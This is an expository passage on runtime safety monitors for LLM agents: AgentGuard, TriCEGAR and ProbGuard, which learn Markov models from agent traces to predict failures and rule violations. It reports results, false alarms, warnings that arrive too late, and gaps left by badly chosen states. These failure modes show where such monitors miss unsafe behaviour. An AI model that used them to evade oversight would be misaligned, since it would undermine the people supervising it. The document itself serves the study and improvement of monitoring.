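One can learn a Markov model from records of the whole agent's behavior instead of testing each leaf. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) does this while the agent works. The developer defines a small set of states, such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug", and the program records each tool call and the state that follows. It counts these transitions to estimate their probabilities, then passes the resulting Markov decision process to Storm.

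Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. A low probability of success could prompt a person to intervene, and a very high expected number of steps could reveal a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper doesn't measure how often AgentGuard's predictions come true.

Choosing the states by hand takes a lot of work, and the choice may have to change whenever the agent does. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the states automatically. It builds a decision tree of simple tests, such as "has the agent written any files?", and picks the tests that best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf of the decision tree becomes a state of the Markov model. *TriCEGAR* also flags runs that are very improbable given earlier runs.

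The team tried this on 1,000 normal records of randomized file operations and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. The program detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reading to writing. It also raised many false alarms about the ratio, probably because some states combined different kinds of behavior. The team hadn't finished a planned step that would split such states.

TriCEGAR treats the choice of tool as nondeterministic and calculates the maximum probability of success (Pmax) and the minimum probability of failure (Pmin). Both figures assume the best possible choice of tools, though Koohestani and colleagues call them conservative. A warning based on the minimum probability of failure comes only when even the best choices would probably fail. A cautious warning would use the maximum probability of failure.

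### Predicting violations before they happen

The most thoroughly tested of these systems is ProbGuard, which is meant to intervene before an agent breaks a rule (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, *ProbGuard*, 2025; first titled *Pro2Guard*). In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. An expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. Each possible combination of these facts is a state.

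ProbGuard counts the steps between states in recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, so this step gets a probability of about 17 percent. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every step that the expert considers possible, so that a step missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. While the robot works, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

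Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites this result as a 65 percent reduction in unsafe actions. One task in seven was still unsafe, so the warning can't replace a guard that blocks forbidden actions. When the possible results were calculated in advance, each lookup took less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

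The team also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, but its warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless, particularly since the check itself took about 0.1 seconds. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the earlier warning doesn't show that it could tell unsafe drives from safe ones.

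ProbGuard includes a theorem that gives the number of recorded runs needed to make the learned probabilities reliable. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the driving models needed 185 to 1,016 runs and the household models needed 530 to about 100,000. The experiments used 30 per scenario or task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models, so the theorem doesn't cover the results in the table.

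With so few runs, the estimated risk depends on how a method treats unseen events. TriCEGAR gives a step that never occurred a probability of zero, so in a model learned from 30 runs without an accident, the estimated accident risk may be zero. Yet by the formula for runs without a violation, 30 such runs can't rule out an accident rate of 9 percent. ProbGuard avoids the zero with its extra counts, but the estimated probability of a rare accident then depends heavily on the number added.

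### What the Markov assumption leaves out

More records can't correct a model whose states leave out something important. Suppose half of all files are clear cases, which ChooseAction archives at the first call, and half are doubtful cases, which it keeps at every call. An engineer records 20 runs, ten of each kind, and stops any run that reaches ten calls. The records contain 110 calls, with 10 "archive" answers and 100 "keep" answers.

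If the only state is "backup exists, file present", the learned chance of archiving is 10/110, or 9 percent per call. The Markov chain then predicts that the agent will archive 61 percent of files within ten calls and every file eventually. The agent actually archives half of them, all at the first call. After ten "keep" answers, the chain still predicts a 9 percent chance that the next call will archive the file, but the true chance is zero. A million records of the same kind would give the same wrong prediction, and the loop would still go undetected.

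If the state included the number of earlier "keep" answers, the records would show that the agent archived ten of 20 files at the first call and none afterwards. But a language model may respond to anything in its prompt, including the wording of an error message 20 steps earlier, and each fact added to the state can double the number of states. Each state then gets fewer visits, so more runs are needed.

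Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results. Their theorem limits the error from having too few records, but not the error from badly chosen states. An engineer can check for the second kind by setting some runs aside, predicting their outcomes with the learned model, and comparing the predictions with what happened, separately for short and long histories. In the file example, the model would fail this comparison at the second call.
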